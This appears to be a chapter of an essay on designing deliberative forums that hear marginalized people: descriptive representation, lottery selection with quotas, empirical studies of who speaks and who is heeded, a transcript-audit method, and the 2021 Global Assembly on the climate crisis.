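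One good reason to have a common forum is that separate groups lose evidence, as the two groups did in the earlier example of nine people answering a yes-or-no question. Another is that groups make claims that only a wider forum can compare. The domestic worker's forum would probably recommend higher wages for carers, the disabled man's would recommend more hours of help, and each could agree unanimously without noticing the other's problem. In *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere*, Fraser writes that fair and inclusive publicity should discredit views that can't withstand scrutiny. If the members of an incel forum never have to defend their claims in front of women, they are unlikely to discover that those claims are wrong.

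Separate forums can also endanger the people inside them. Suppose the elders of a religious minority report through its forum that members are content with the community's marriage rules. A young woman who disagrees may be unable to say so there. She can bypass the elders if a common forum will hear her directly, but not if each forum has the final say on its own members. She may also need a counterpublic of her own, with other women from the same community. So the reasoning that supports separate forums also supports further forums within each group, and some outside body that can protect people from their own group.

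Even a common forum that receives plenty of testimony might discount it, as Slaviero thinks Norway's authorities did. This is the argument for letting several forums reach their own conclusions instead of seeking a common verdict. They need not all make the same mistake, and agreement between them is better evidence than agreement within one forum. In the earlier illustration, convergence in a forum that had stopped hearing its objectors justified only about 57% confidence. If three such forums reached the same view independently, their agreement would justify about 70%. This advantage shrinks if the forums all read the same books or copy one another, so it is greatest when they form their views before comparing them.

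A common forum can also operate without ever issuing a verdict. The World Social Forum, a gathering of activists that first met in Brazil in 2001, takes no positions as a body. Participants meet, argue and form alliances, then go home to act on their own conclusions. *Le forum social mondial est il une sphere publique transnationale* (2022) reports that Fraser sees it as a new kind of public sphere that crosses national borders. People can share evidence and compare claims in a forum like this, but it can't protect the young woman from her elders or stop one group from making an irreversible choice for everybody else.

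On most questions, then, a common forum without a common verdict seems good enough. A common verdict becomes necessary when one group's choice would take away another group's choice, or when members need protection from their own group. But people disagree about which questions these are. The Norwegian government could say that a national law on schools concerns everyone in Norway, while the Sámi Parliament could say that teaching Sámi children their own languages mainly concerns the Sámi. Fraser thinks that nobody can settle in advance what counts as a common concern, and that the participants have to argue it out. They could at least require whoever wants a common verdict to show who would be harmed if the group decided for itself.

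## Selecting who takes part

Who participates matters a great deal if the participants have to settle by argument which questions concern everyone. Political theorists call it "descriptive representation" when a group's representatives share its members' characteristics or experiences, as when a farmer represents farmers or a woman represents women.

### Why shared experience might help

Most theorists of democracy have rejected descriptive representation. They argue that a representative's job is to serve people's interests, and that a right-handed politician will vote for left-handers' interests if left-handers can vote him out. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, accepts this argument for voting but thinks it fails for deliberation, where nobody knows in advance what will come up. Her answer to the title's question is a "contingent yes". Shared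 experience matters most when a group distrusts the people who would otherwise speak for it, or when an issue is so new that parties and candidates have taken no position. It also matters when others have long treated the group as unfit to rule, or when its members have little reason to regard the government as legitimate.

In 1993, US Senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew the United Daughters of the Confederacy's patent on a design that included the Confederate flag. Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black senator, objected so forcefully that enough colleagues changed sides to defeat it. Nobody had campaigned on the issue, and Mansbridge believes the amendment would have passed unnoticed without her objection. This is close to the kind of evidence premise (1) needs, since the other senators had the same text and missed what was wrong with it. But some of them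 may have understood the problem and changed their votes because she had made the matter public.

Mansbridge's example of distrust is more speculative. In 1970, Senator Birch Bayh suggested new wording for the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional guarantee of equal rights for women. The amendment's supporters distrusted him, and one of his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". They rejected his wording as too weak. Mansbridge thinks the new wording would have removed an uncertainty that later helped defeat the amendment. She also thinks a powerful woman senator might have persuaded the supporters to accept it.

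The benefit also varies between groups. Mansbridge cites research by Claudine Gay, who found that Black Americans were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was Black. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study for women and found no such difference. Easier contact with constituents would matter little in a forum chosen by lottery, because its members have no constituents. The Moseley-Braun case is more relevant because the benefit there came from what one member could tell the others.

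The political theorist Anne Phillips, who wrote *The Politics of Presence* (1995), argues that parties offer packages of ideas that leave out some concerns, and that voters can't correct this by choosing between packages. In *The politics of presence revisited* (Phillips and Asenbaum, 2023), she still considers descriptive representation necessary but grants that its value depends on context and on how people's identities combine.

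### Sharing a perspective without sharing opinions

The most common objection to descriptive representation is that it encourages essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share some nature that nobody else has. If only women can represent women, it seems to follow that any woman can represent any other, whatever her politics, race or class, and that women can't represent men.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young replies by distinguishing three things that a representative might share with other people. Young (2006), *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, a translation of a chapter from her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, defines interests as what people need to achieve their ends, and opinions as their principles, values and priorities. It defines a perspective as the set of experiences, questions and assumptions that people have because of their position in society. People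 who share a perspective have a common starting point for reasoning but may reach different conclusions.

Young gives the example of the *Pittsburgh Courier*, a Black newspaper whose opinion pages ranged from far-right libertarianism to far-left socialism. Its writers agreed on very little, but they paid attention to the same events and asked similar questions about them. In another case, several women on Senator Robert Packwood's staff accused him of sexual harassment in 1992, and many senators were reluctant to hold hearings. Women from both houses of Congress called a press conference to demand an inquiry. These legislators disagreed about politics and about whether he was guilty, but agreed that the accusations were serious enough to investigate.

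In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Young also defines a group by its members' similar relations to others, such as relations of power, rather than by a shared attribute. She warns that attempts to define a shared identity tend to treat some members' experience as normal and to silence the rest. Mansbridge similarly looks to a group's history instead of an inner nature. She bases her case for reserving seats on the barriers the group has faced, so the case lapses if those barriers disappear.

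These replies avoid any claim that group members think alike, but they make the benefit harder to measure, because it is hard to tell when a perspective with no fixed content is missing. Organizers could compare the questions raised by panels with and without members of a group, since Young expects the difference to appear in the questions and not in the votes.

### How organizers fill the seats

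Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, describe the usual procedure for a citizens' assembly:

1. **Invitation.** Organizers send out thousands of invitations.
2. **Pool.** The people who accept become the pool of volunteers.
3. **Quotas.** Organizers set upper and lower limits for traits such as gender, age, race, education and political opinion. A 100-person panel for Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, as well as 30 to 36 people with degrees.
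4. **Lottery.** A computer draws a panel at random from the pool, within the quotas.
5. **Replacements.** Organizers choose alternates in advance, because it is too late to recruit anyone once people fail to turn up.

Even a random draw can give people unequal chances of a seat when the panel has to meet quotas. Suppose a panel has two seats, and the quotas require one man and one woman, one of them a graduate and the other not. The pool contains nine men with degrees, nine women without, one man without a degree (Ben) and one woman with a degree (Ana). Ben can serve only with Ana, and she only with him. Of the 82 pairs that meet the quotas, 81 leave both of them out. If a computer picks one of the 82 pairs at random, Ben and Ana each have about a 1% chance of a seat, and everyone else has about 11%.

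In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published an algorithm that addresses this problem. It assigns probabilities to many possible panels so that the person least likely to be selected has as high a chance as the quotas allow. It then raises the next lowest chance, and so on, before drawing one panel. In the example, it would pick Ben and Ana together 10% of the time, which gives all twenty people a 10% chance.

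Quotas often make equal chances impossible. If ten seats must go half to graduates and half to non-graduates, and the pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, each graduate has about a 6% chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 25% chance. The algorithm can't remove this gap. It mainly helps people with unusual combinations of traits, like Ben and Ana, and only after they have volunteered.

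### Where people go missing

Suppose organizers invite 10,000 people, 1,000 of whom belong to a marginalized group. If 1% of the group and 3% of everyone else accept, the pool contains ten members of the group and 270 other people. A quota of ten seats out of 100 restores the group's share, but all ten volunteers get in, so there is no lottery among them. They may be more confident, less busy or more trusting of officials than the 990 who said no.

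In *Gender Dynamics in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Ciesla and Cirone call it an open question what kinds of people accept such invitations. Organizers could learn something about this by giving the volunteers' survey to a random sample of those who declined, and paying them to answer it.

Whoever selects the participants also has to decide which traits get quotas. Critics of descriptive representation have long asked whether redheads and left-handers should have seats too. Mansbridge answers that they should when their perspective bears on the decision, as left-handers' does on the design of surgical instruments. To choose groups for extra representation, she suggests asking whether the group has fewer representatives than chance would predict, whether its members think they can represent themselves adequately, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately kept them out.

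Quotas are sensible, but organizers can set them only for groups they have noticed. A lottery without quotas at least gives people a chance of being selected even if nobody has thought of their group. Organizers can also select for experience, for instance by reserving seats for former prisoners in a forum on prisons, although people may not want to reveal that experience.

In *A Contingent 'Yes' Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge agrees that an Indigenous people with a treaty right to representation should have it whatever its share of the population. This claim rests on what others owe the group, so it holds even if the group's members know nothing that others don't.

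A panel can also meet a separate quota for each trait and still leave out a group. If a 100-person panel must have 50 women and 20 members of an ethnic minority, organizers can meet both quotas with 20 minority men and no minority women. They could set quotas for combinations of traits instead, but two genders, four age groups, five ethnic groups, three levels of education and three political opinions make 360 combinations, far more than there are seats.

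Some of the people chosen don't come. Assos and colleagues compared dropouts across 25 assemblies, three in the United States and 22 in Canada. Dropout was unusually common among Indigenous panelists, racial minorities, young people, and those with less stable housing or the least schooling. The likely reasons include illness, work, and transport or childcare that falls through, which people with less money find harder to overcome.

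Some organizers recruit a duplicate panel as alternates, while others add members from groups in which they expect dropouts. Assos and colleagues instead use data from past assemblies to estimate each panelist's chance of dropping out. Their program simulates many possible sets of absentees and picks the alternates who would best restore the quotas on average. In tests on real assembly data, this method improved representation and needed fewer alternates than the usual methods.

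The method assumes that people drop out independently, an assumption that would fail if a transport strike kept everyone from one district at home. Any replacement also has limits. If a woman in temporary housing drops out because she has to move that weekend, an alternate who also lives in temporary housing restores the quota, but the alternate didn't have to move. Paying for childcare and transport, or changing the date, might keep the first woman on the panel.

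### How many seats a small group gets

Even if organizers could avoid all these losses and fill 100 seats by a simple lottery of all humanity, small groups would still often have no members among those chosen.

| Group's share of humanity | No seats | One or two seats | Three or more seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 37% | 55% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.5% | 0.02% |

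A group that makes up 1% of humanity has about 80 million members. If a forum's 100 members are drawn at random from all of humanity, the chance that the group gets no seat is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The forum would need about 300 members to give the group a 95% chance of at least one seat, and about 3,000 to give the same chance to a group a tenth as large.

Mansbridge gives several reasons why a group often needs more than one seat, although one person can make a good point alone, as Moseley-Braun did. Members develop new ideas together, and they may hesitate to voice an unpopular view without support. Others may not believe that a view is widespread if they hear it from only one person. Much of the work also happens in committees, and one person can't sit on all of them.

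Mansbridge's most important reason is that members of a group disagree. In Congress, William Gray declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget because he chaired the House Budget Committee, while George Crockett condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. She thinks Congress represented Black Americans better with both men than it would have with only one.

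A single member may also have little effect. An Illinois commission on the status of women had one Black woman among its 16 members when it debated a law on sexual assault. The law shifted the burden of proving consent to the accused, which raised particular concerns for Black women because of the history of lynching and police racism. Mansbridge could not tell whether the commission discussed those concerns in any depth, if at all.

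### What reserved seats buy and cost

Organizers can guarantee a small group several seats by oversampling, which means giving it more seats than its share of the population. If they reserve three of 100 seats for a group that makes up 1% of humanity, the group's chance of getting at least three seats rises from 8% to 100%. Each member of the group becomes three times as likely to get a seat as in an equal lottery, while everyone else's chance falls by only about 2%.

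Each additional group given extra seats lowers the chance of selection for people outside the groups. If twenty groups, each containing a different 1% of humanity, get three of the 100 seats each, a fifth of humanity holds 60 seats and could outvote the other four-fifths, who hold 40. Someone outside the groups then has half the chance of selection that an equal lottery would give, and a sixth of the chance of someone inside them.

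Mansbridge's distinction between deliberating and voting suggests a way to limit this drawback. A deliberation needs enough people to express each relevant perspective, but a fair vote on conflicting interests needs each side to have power in proportion to its numbers. Organizers could therefore oversample for the discussion and weight the votes. In the example, each member in a reserved seat would have a third of a vote and every other member would have two, which would restore the original shares of 20% and 80%. But members whose votes count a sixth as much as the others' may feel like lesser members, and the others may treat them that way.

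Oversampling can't help every small group at once. If humanity consisted of 1,000 groups of equal size, a 100-seat forum could give three seats each to only 33 of them. A forum that met repeatedly could give every group a turn within 31 sittings, but the question that mattered most to a group might still come up when it was absent.

### Locations and standpoints

In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose assemblies that would decide about the use of personal data. They say that a demographic make-up similar to the community's ensures that an assembly "reflects the perspectives and lived experiences of the broader community". This is too optimistic even about perspectives, because people who volunteer and stay can differ in outlook from demographically similar people who don't. Readers could also easily take it as a promise that the assembly's members will know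 whatever marginalized groups have learned about their situation.

New Hampshire shows why that doesn't follow. In the 1970s, its legislature had a higher share of women than any other state's, but the political scientist Irene Diamond found that most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and attracted many older homemakers who had little confidence and little interest in a political career. This fits the achievement thesis, because the women shared a social location but did not need to have developed a critical understanding of it with others to be selected.

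A domestic worker whom organizers choose by lot brings experiences and questions that the planners may lack. But on Young's account of perspectives, her social position doesn't determine how she interprets those experiences. If she has never compared her job with anyone else's, she may think that her employer is unusually mean or that she is bad at saying no. In that case, the organizers have selected someone who has the relevant social position but not a standpoint.

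Organizers could give a domestic worker time with other domestic workers before the forum meets. They could also let an organization of domestic workers choose some of the forum's members. Young points out that people in a random sample have no active connection to a constituency, whereas a delegate has to answer to the people who sent her. But delegates may speak mainly for the organization's leaders, and workers who have no organization get no delegate.

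A forum on care work could use both methods, drawing two domestic workers by lot and asking an organization to send a third. Suppose the delegate said that most workers want the right to refuse extra hours, but the other two had never heard anyone ask for it. The forum would then have reason to find out whether the delegate had noticed something the others had missed or was speaking for only a few workers.

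## Checking who speaks and who is heeded

A domestic worker can have a seat in a forum on care and still have no influence on it. She may say very little, or the others may nod politely at her point and move on. Organizers can count seats before the first meeting, but they have to study the discussion to learn whether anyone listened to her.

### What the critics predict

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), the political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that the citizens who are better at putting their case in the calm, general terms that deliberation rewards tend to be those who already have status. Listeners also discount certain speakers however well they argue, often without either side noticing. A better argument can't solve this problem, because the people who most need to hear it are discounting the speaker.

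Young called this "internal exclusion", as opposed to external exclusion, which keeps people out of the discussion altogether. People are internally excluded when the other participants ignore, dismiss or patronize them. She recommended greeting every participant publicly and making room for rhetoric and storytelling as well as formal argument. A later reworking, which draws on Fricker, separates a symbolic form of internal exclusion from an epistemic one. The domestic worker is excluded symbolically if the chair forgets to welcome her, and epistemically if the chair welcomes her but nobody believes her account of her hours or understands what she means by being unable to refuse. Storytelling may not help with the epistemic form, because listeners have to trust the narrator and see that her story is about more than one unlucky person.

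Researchers can test these criticisms by measuring how long people speak, whether a group's opinions move towards those of its advantaged members, and whether others take up what a speaker says. These measures can give different results, since someone can talk for twenty minutes without persuading anyone or receiving a reply.

### Speaking time

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) varied how many women each experimental group contained and whether it had to decide by majority or unanimously. In most groups, women spoke for less than 75% as long as men. The gap disappeared when women were few and the group had to be unanimous, and also when women were many and the majority decided. Under majority rule, outnumbered women spoke less and were rated less influential than outnumbered men, so being in a minority doesn't fully explain why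 the women spoke less.

Most of the other evidence comes from Deliberative Polls. Organizers recruit participants, ideally at random, and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants talk in small moderated groups, question experts, and fill in a private survey before and after. They don't have to reach a decision together.

*Equal Partners in Dialogue?* (Gerber 2014) reports on Europolis, a 2009 poll in Brussels that brought together about 350 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union. Gerber analyzed 13 of its 25 groups as they discussed immigration, with interpreters, for about an hour and a half. One person spoke for more than 26 minutes, and eleven people said nothing. Allowing for other differences, women spoke for about half as long as men. The estimated gap was larger for people from Central and Eastern European countries that had joined the EU since 2004,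 but it was not statistically significant. Both gaps tended to be larger in groups with a greater mix of nationalities. The gender gap shrank a good deal when Gerber left out the people who never spoke, so part of it came from women who stayed silent.

Kim (2025), in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?*, analyzed 9,810 speeches by 664 young Americans in 116 group sessions, held over two days on an online platform with automated moderation. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, allowing for race and education. White participants spoke 22% and then 27% longer than participants of colour, and those with at least a bachelor's degree spoke 30% and then 54% longer than those still studying for one.

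The least educated participants fit this pattern less well. They were more likely to stay silent on the first day, when the topic was electoral reform. On the second day, when the topics were a climate jobs programme and economic inequality, they spoke 26% longer than the bachelor's students. Perhaps they had more to say about those subjects, or needed a day to get used to the format.

Kim's figures look more precise than they are. For the first day, Kim's range of uncertainty for the gap between men and women is only 33% to 36%. It comes from a Poisson model, which is meant for counting separate events, such as calls to a switchboard. Seconds of speech aren't separate events, because someone who is talking now will probably still be talking a second from now. Under this model, the variance of speaking times should be about equal to their mean, but on the first day it was about 200 times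 the mean. A rough correction widens the range to about 15% to 55%. The gap is probably real, but the data are too imprecise to distinguish a gap of 34% from one of, say, 25%.

Gender, race and education together also explained only 2 or 3% of the variation in speaking time, so an organizer can't use them to predict how much someone will talk.

Siu (2017), in *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, found no such gender gap across five American polls with 1,474 participants. Men and women didn't differ significantly in how many minutes they spoke or how many words or statements they contributed. In a poll on health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. But only two of the five polls had transcripts that identified individual speakers, and both were apparently online polls where people joined by voice and queued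 to speak. Gerber cites face-to-face polls in Denmark and Finland that did have gender gaps, and suggests that more anonymous settings may weaken social dominance. Kim's poll was also online, though, and the men still talked more.

### Influence on opinions

People who talk longer don't necessarily persuade anyone. Kim counted a group as "dominated" on an issue if its average opinion moved towards the view its advantaged members had held beforehand. Kim defined "advantaged" in eleven ways, using gender, race, education and combinations of them. Depending on the definition, 48% to 58% of group-issue pairs were dominated. Kim takes this as evidence against the claim that advantaged people consistently dominate deliberation.

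But about half is also roughly what one would expect if opinions drifted at random. When Kim counted men as the advantaged members, groups moved towards them in 55.4% of 448 cases. If each case were a coin toss, the figure would fall between about 45% and 55% nineteen times out of twenty, so the men's result is slightly high. But each group discussed several issues, so the cases aren't independent and the true range is wider. Kim's results don't establish whether men had extra influence. The participants were also mostly a convenience sample recruited through colleges, and they probably differed less in status than an employer and her cleaner do.

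Siu's results are similar. On average, 51.5% of groups moved towards the men's opinion, 54.2% towards that of the better educated, 52.6% towards that of people with higher incomes and 48.4% towards that of white participants.

*Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) has by far the most data, with 2,601 cases from 21 polls. Groups moved towards the men's view in 46% of cases, the better-educated members' view in 45% and the richer members' view in 49%. On average men and women moved towards each other, and men moved slightly further. These results don't independently confirm Siu's, because the 21 polls appear to include all five of hers.

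Luskin and colleagues expected groups to move towards the advantaged about half the time, and they treat a result near half as a sign of good deliberation. They reason that people who mainly weigh the merits have no general reason to move either way. Confident people should pull the others along if a discussion runs mainly on social pressure, so groups would then move towards the advantaged much more often than not.

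Random changes in how people fill in a survey would produce the same result, but they probably can't explain all the movement. On a scale from 0 to 1, individuals' answers changed by about 0.2 on average and group averages changed by 0.09. Random changes of that size would shift the average of a fifteen-person group by only about 0.05. Something made people in the same group move together, but it may not have been the discussion, since they had all read the same briefing and heard the same experts. If the briefing reflected an advantaged point of view and everyone moved towards it, this measure might not count that as domination, because the only advantaged opinions it includes are those of people in the room.

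Kim also tested whether people moved towards the views of the most expressive quarter of their group, meaning those who scored highest on a mix of speaking time, turns, arguments and formal language. Two of the eight topics showed an overall effect, with people moving towards the expressive members' view on one and away from it on the other.

Studies of other kinds of discussion have found more influence. Kim cites a field experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which educated group leaders strongly influenced less educated participants. In another study, jurors of colour changed their minds more often than white jurors did, and this altered verdicts. Luskin and colleagues think the design of Deliberative Polls protects against such influence, because participants don't have to agree, don't vote by show of hands and give their opinions in private. That design suits a forum that only needs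 to inform its members, but a forum that aims at a "final answer" for humanity is more like a jury because it has to reach a verdict.

### Uptake

Gerber measured each person's uptake by counting how many other group members referred neutrally or respectfully to something that person had said. Scores ranged from 0 to 10. Working-class participants scored 39% lower than others. Women and people from the newer EU countries showed no clear overall disadvantage, though women scored lower in the groups with the widest mix of nationalities.

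People who spoke more often also received more references, with a correlation of 0.73. Gerber compares this with Sanders's review of jury research, which concluded that an argument's success depends on having a talkative person to promote it. Gerber also points out that frequent speakers may keep repeating themselves and that someone who speaks only once may say something new. A forum looking for overlooked moral knowledge therefore especially needs to notice people who speak once, as well as encourage quiet people to speak.

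Gerber also looked at who referred to whom. Men and women both mostly picked up points made by men. Similarly, participants of all classes mostly picked up points made by middle- and upper-class participants, and people from both older and newer EU countries mostly picked up points made by those from the older ones. The dominant members weren't simply ignoring working-class participants, who in 11 of the 13 groups received more references from them than from the less prominent members. Gerber suggests that the less prominent members may share the bias towards advantaged groups that Jost reported. Another explanation is that dominant speakers talked more and so gave everyone more to refer to. With only 13 groups, it is hard to tell.

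The transcripts can't show whether people discounted a working-class speaker or just found her point less interesting. An experiment can, by keeping the words the same and changing the speaker. Kim reports that Beauvais (2021) did this and found that identical arguments carried less authority when they came from a character who appeared to be a woman. Since the arguments were equally good, this is close to direct evidence of testimonial injustice. It is also some of the best evidence for premise (2), that a forum discounts what marginalized people know, though it concerns only gender and doesn't show whether smaller forums would do better.

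A speaker is also heeded when what they say changes the topic of the meeting. Kim cites Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019), who found that women in South Indian village assemblies were at a disadvantage in setting the agenda. Surveys about a fixed list of policies would miss this because they leave out subjects that never came up.

Even scores for the quality of people's arguments can be biased. According to Kim, working-class participants in Europolis scored lower on a standard index of deliberative quality mainly because they didn't mention the global economy, not because they gave fewer reasons. The researchers had treated mentions of the global economy as a sign of concern for the common good. A cleaner who explains what a policy would do to the other cleaners in her building could lose points for the same reason. In Siu's polls, by contrast, groups with more white members and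 groups with more educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions. Siu suggests that people who are used to being believed may feel less need to explain themselves.

### Considerations that nobody voiced

Suppose five employers and five domestic workers use a 0-to-10 scale to rate a proposal to pay the workers more in exchange for flexible hours. The employers' average is 6 and the workers' is 4, so the group's average is 5. After they discuss the proposal, the group's average is 4.8. It has moved away from the employers' initial average, so by the usual measure the employers didn't dominate the group.

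But nobody mentioned that "flexible" might mean the employer could ask for any evening. One worker had thought of this but kept quiet because her employer's cousin was in the room. If she had spoken, the average might have fallen to 2. The survey compares opinions before and after the meeting, and her point is missing from both. The average would also have been 4.8 if she had raised the point and everyone had weighed it fairly and found it unimportant.

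The same thing can happen when people hear a point but don't understand it. The Ithaca teenager said her job made her feel "uptight". Anyone who took this as a remark about her nerves would have had no reason to think differently about the customers.

The relevant opinion is the one people would have reached if they had heard and understood everything relevant. Luskin and colleagues call something close to this a "full-consideration" attitude, meaning what someone would think with unlimited information and reflection, and they grant that it can never be known. No measure based only on how far opinions moved can reveal it, however large the sample. This is how a researcher might encounter premise (3), that a forum can't reliably detect its own loss.

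Researchers can find some of what is missing by other means. They could ask members privately what they wanted to say but didn't. They could also take a consideration raised in a separate forum, such as a meeting of domestic workers, introduce it in half of the common forum's groups, and see whether those groups reach different opinions from the rest. Neither method would uncover a wrong that nobody can put into words yet.

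### Decision rules, numbers and facilitators

Changing the decision rule or the group's composition has the best experimental support among the remedies organizers might try. Unanimity probably helps outnumbered women because the group can't finish without their consent. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found that when women were few and the majority ruled, women who spoke met more hostile interruptions than supportive ones, and then lost influence in their own view and in other people's. Supportive interruptions outnumbered hostile ones under unanimity or when women were numerous.

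An organizer dividing 20 women and 80 men into ten groups could put two women in each group and require unanimity. She could also put five women in each of four groups and use majority rule, but the other six groups would then have no women. The unanimous groups seem better if everyone needs to hear what the women know. But a rule that helps women may not help every marginalized group equally. Unanimity protects anyone who is outnumbered, including one rich man in a group of tenants, and it hardly works in a forum of hundreds.

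It may also conflict with the advice of Luskin and colleagues, who think confident people dominate because of pressure to agree. A forum could try to get both benefits by requiring everyone's consent to end discussion of a point, then voting on the point by secret ballot. A member who felt nobody had answered her could keep the discussion open without having to hold out against everyone on the conclusion. These studies did not test the combination, and stubborn members could use it to waste time.

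Facilitators are the most common remedy. Dillard (2013), who studies public deliberation, distinguishes passive, moderate and active styles. A passive facilitator enforces turns, a moderate one keeps the conversation moving without adding anything new, and an active one interprets what people say and contributes almost like a participant. If the group skips over the domestic worker's remark about evenings, a passive facilitator has no reason to step in, because the worker had her turn. A moderate one could return to the remark and ask for replies. An active one could explain how it relates to the right to refuse, which might help listeners who lack the concept. But he might misunderstand her, and the others might then answer him instead of her. Facilitators also have prejudices of their own, and they can't make participants listen.

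Facilitation is popular, but the evidence about its effects is limited. Gerber describes the research on facilitators as mixed, and says they intervened more in some Europolis groups than in others. Siu thinks trained moderators may be the most important reason privileged people didn't dominate her polls. But she didn't compare these polls with ones that lacked trained moderators, so she can't separate the moderators' effect from that of the briefings, experts or recruitment. A forum with many small groups could test the effects of different facilitation styles by assigning them to groups at random and having the transcripts coded by people who don't know which style each group had.

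### Auditing a transcript

Anyone with a transcript and a list of members can carry out a basic check in a few hours.

1. **Count the silent members first.** Then compare each group's share of the words with its share of the seats. If domestic workers have 30% of the seats and 18% of the words, they spoke 60% as much as their numbers would predict.
2. **Mark the interruptions.** Note whether each one supported the speaker or cut her off, and whether she got to finish.
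3. **List the considerations.** Write down every distinct point in the words of the person who first made it. Two people should do this separately and compare lists, since a single reader may miss what the meeting missed.
4. **Follow each point.** Record whether the next few speakers ignored it, acknowledged it without replying, answered it or restated it wrongly. Check also whether someone else raised it later and got the credit.
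5. **Look for it in the final text.** If it isn't there, find out whether anyone gave a reason for dropping it.
6. **Compare answered points, not total references.** People who talk more receive more references, so the useful figure is the share of each group's points that got an answer.
7. **Hide the speakers.** Give outside readers the unanswered points and some of the answered ones, all in plain paraphrase and without names. If the readers find both equally relevant, the quality of the points probably doesn't explain the difference.
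8. **Ask what is missing.** Show the list to the members in private, and to people from the same groups who weren't there.

A gap in who gets answered at one meeting may be due to chance. Suppose the domestic workers made six points and got answers to two (a third), while everyone else made 24 and got answers to 16 (two-thirds). If the 18 answers had been spread at random over the 30 points, the workers would have got two or fewer about 15% of the time. One meeting like this is a reason to examine the four unanswered points. If the same pattern appears over several meetings, there is reason to change how the forum runs.

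## Running an assembly for the whole world

An audit of a transcript works best when the transcript records the speaker's own words. In 2021, the first citizens' assembly to draw its members from the whole world met, and most of them needed a translator, so the others heard the translator's version of their remarks. A second assembly followed in 2026, and the European Union ran a large multilingual exercise in 2021 and 2022. These are the closest anyone has come so far to building the forum that a long reflection would need.

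### Finding a hundred people

The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis asked 100 people how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, mostly in groups of four to six, and wrote a declaration that the organizers presented at COP26, the 2021 UN climate conference in Glasgow. In an account for the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the organizers describe this core assembly as one of three activities, alongside local "community assemblies" and a "cultural wave" of work by artists.

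Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, evaluated the core assembly using interviews, surveys, transcripts and their own observations. They had no say in the assembly's decisions, but Curato chaired one of its advisory committees and another evaluator had worked as a notetaker. They interviewed only 13 members, mostly people in difficult circumstances, so the interviews don't show how common those members' experiences were.

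The organizers first had a computer pick 100 random points on the map, favoring densely populated areas. Near each point they found a "community host", usually a local organization, which recruited several candidates. A lottery then chose one candidate per point, so that the members would match the world's population in age, gender, schooling and attitudes to climate change.

On paper, the match was very good. Half the members were women, and about a third had never been to school or had left before they were 12. But the points fell in only 49 countries. A lottery often misses small populations, and none of the points fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places climate change hits hardest.

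The rules required at least two degrees of separation between hosts and the people they recruited, but some hosts recruited friends or colleagues anyway. Lockdowns had made it impossible to knock on doors in many places, and one host in Latin America thought it was too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. A poor person who knew someone at a charity therefore had a better chance of a seat than an equally poor person who didn't, and the quotas couldn't correct for this.

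The opinion quota worked less well than it seemed to. Nearly a third of the members had told recruiters that they did not think climate change was a global crisis, but the evaluators found no climate denial in the discussions they analysed. Perhaps these members changed their minds or kept quiet. Many interviewed members felt they had known too little about climate change to give the recruiters a meaningful answer.

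### Speaking through other people

Members spoke at least thirteen languages, with English as the bridge between them. Of every 100 members, 64 needed a translator, so in about 41% of possible pairs both people did. A remark between them would be translated twice, into English and then out of it, unless they shared another language. Only about 13% of pairs could talk directly in English.

The evaluators watched translators who were short of time reduce members' long remarks to a sentence and leave out the stories. A member from South Asia who understood Hindi heard a woman say one thing and the man translating for her say another. Someone who didn't know Hindi could not have noticed, and neither could anyone auditing an English transcript. An auditor would need the original recording and a second translator to catch this.

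Even perfect translation would not have made the members equal. In November, organizers gave them an automatic translation of the COP26 outcome and asked them to compare it with their own declaration. A fluent English speaker objected that this was unfair, because people like her had been able to follow the news coverage and the others needed time to think. The facilitator let everyone reply later. The speaker was among those who benefited from the unfairness she noticed, which fits Tilton's view that privileged people can learn to see such problems.

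Many members could not have taken part without their hosts, who supplied internet connections and tablets, explained the experts' videos and found translators. One host bought a member new clothes because he was ashamed to appear on camera in his own. But Curato and colleagues also report isolated cases in which hosts failed to pass on money for expenses. Hosts translated the evaluators' surveys for about 60% of the members. Of the respondents, 97% called the experience valuable, but many gave that answer through the organization that had recruited them.

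Every member received $600, though taking part was a much greater burden for some than for others. One woman in South America rode a motorbike twelve kilometres to meet her host, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a Central African conflict zone couldn't go out after curfew, so they asked the translator to come to their home. In South Asia, one woman's brother-in-law asked her husband why she was coming home so late. Others lost sleep or income. The members interviewed still liked the lottery and felt they had learned a lot.

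### What the experts left out

A committee of nine experts advised on the question, the witnesses and the briefing materials. It chose to focus on what could be done within five years, and it paid much more attention to cutting emissions than to adapting to the effects of climate change. The evaluators found the same emphasis in the members' discussions.

The evaluators also found almost nothing about "degrowth", the view that rich economies should stop growing or shrink. This is weak evidence that the experts narrowed the discussion, because the evaluators were looking for positions prominent in the academic literature, and someone who earns a few dollars a day may have no reason to raise this one. The neglect of adaptation is harder to explain this way. Most of the members interviewed had lived through severe effects of climate change, but the discussion made little use of their experience.

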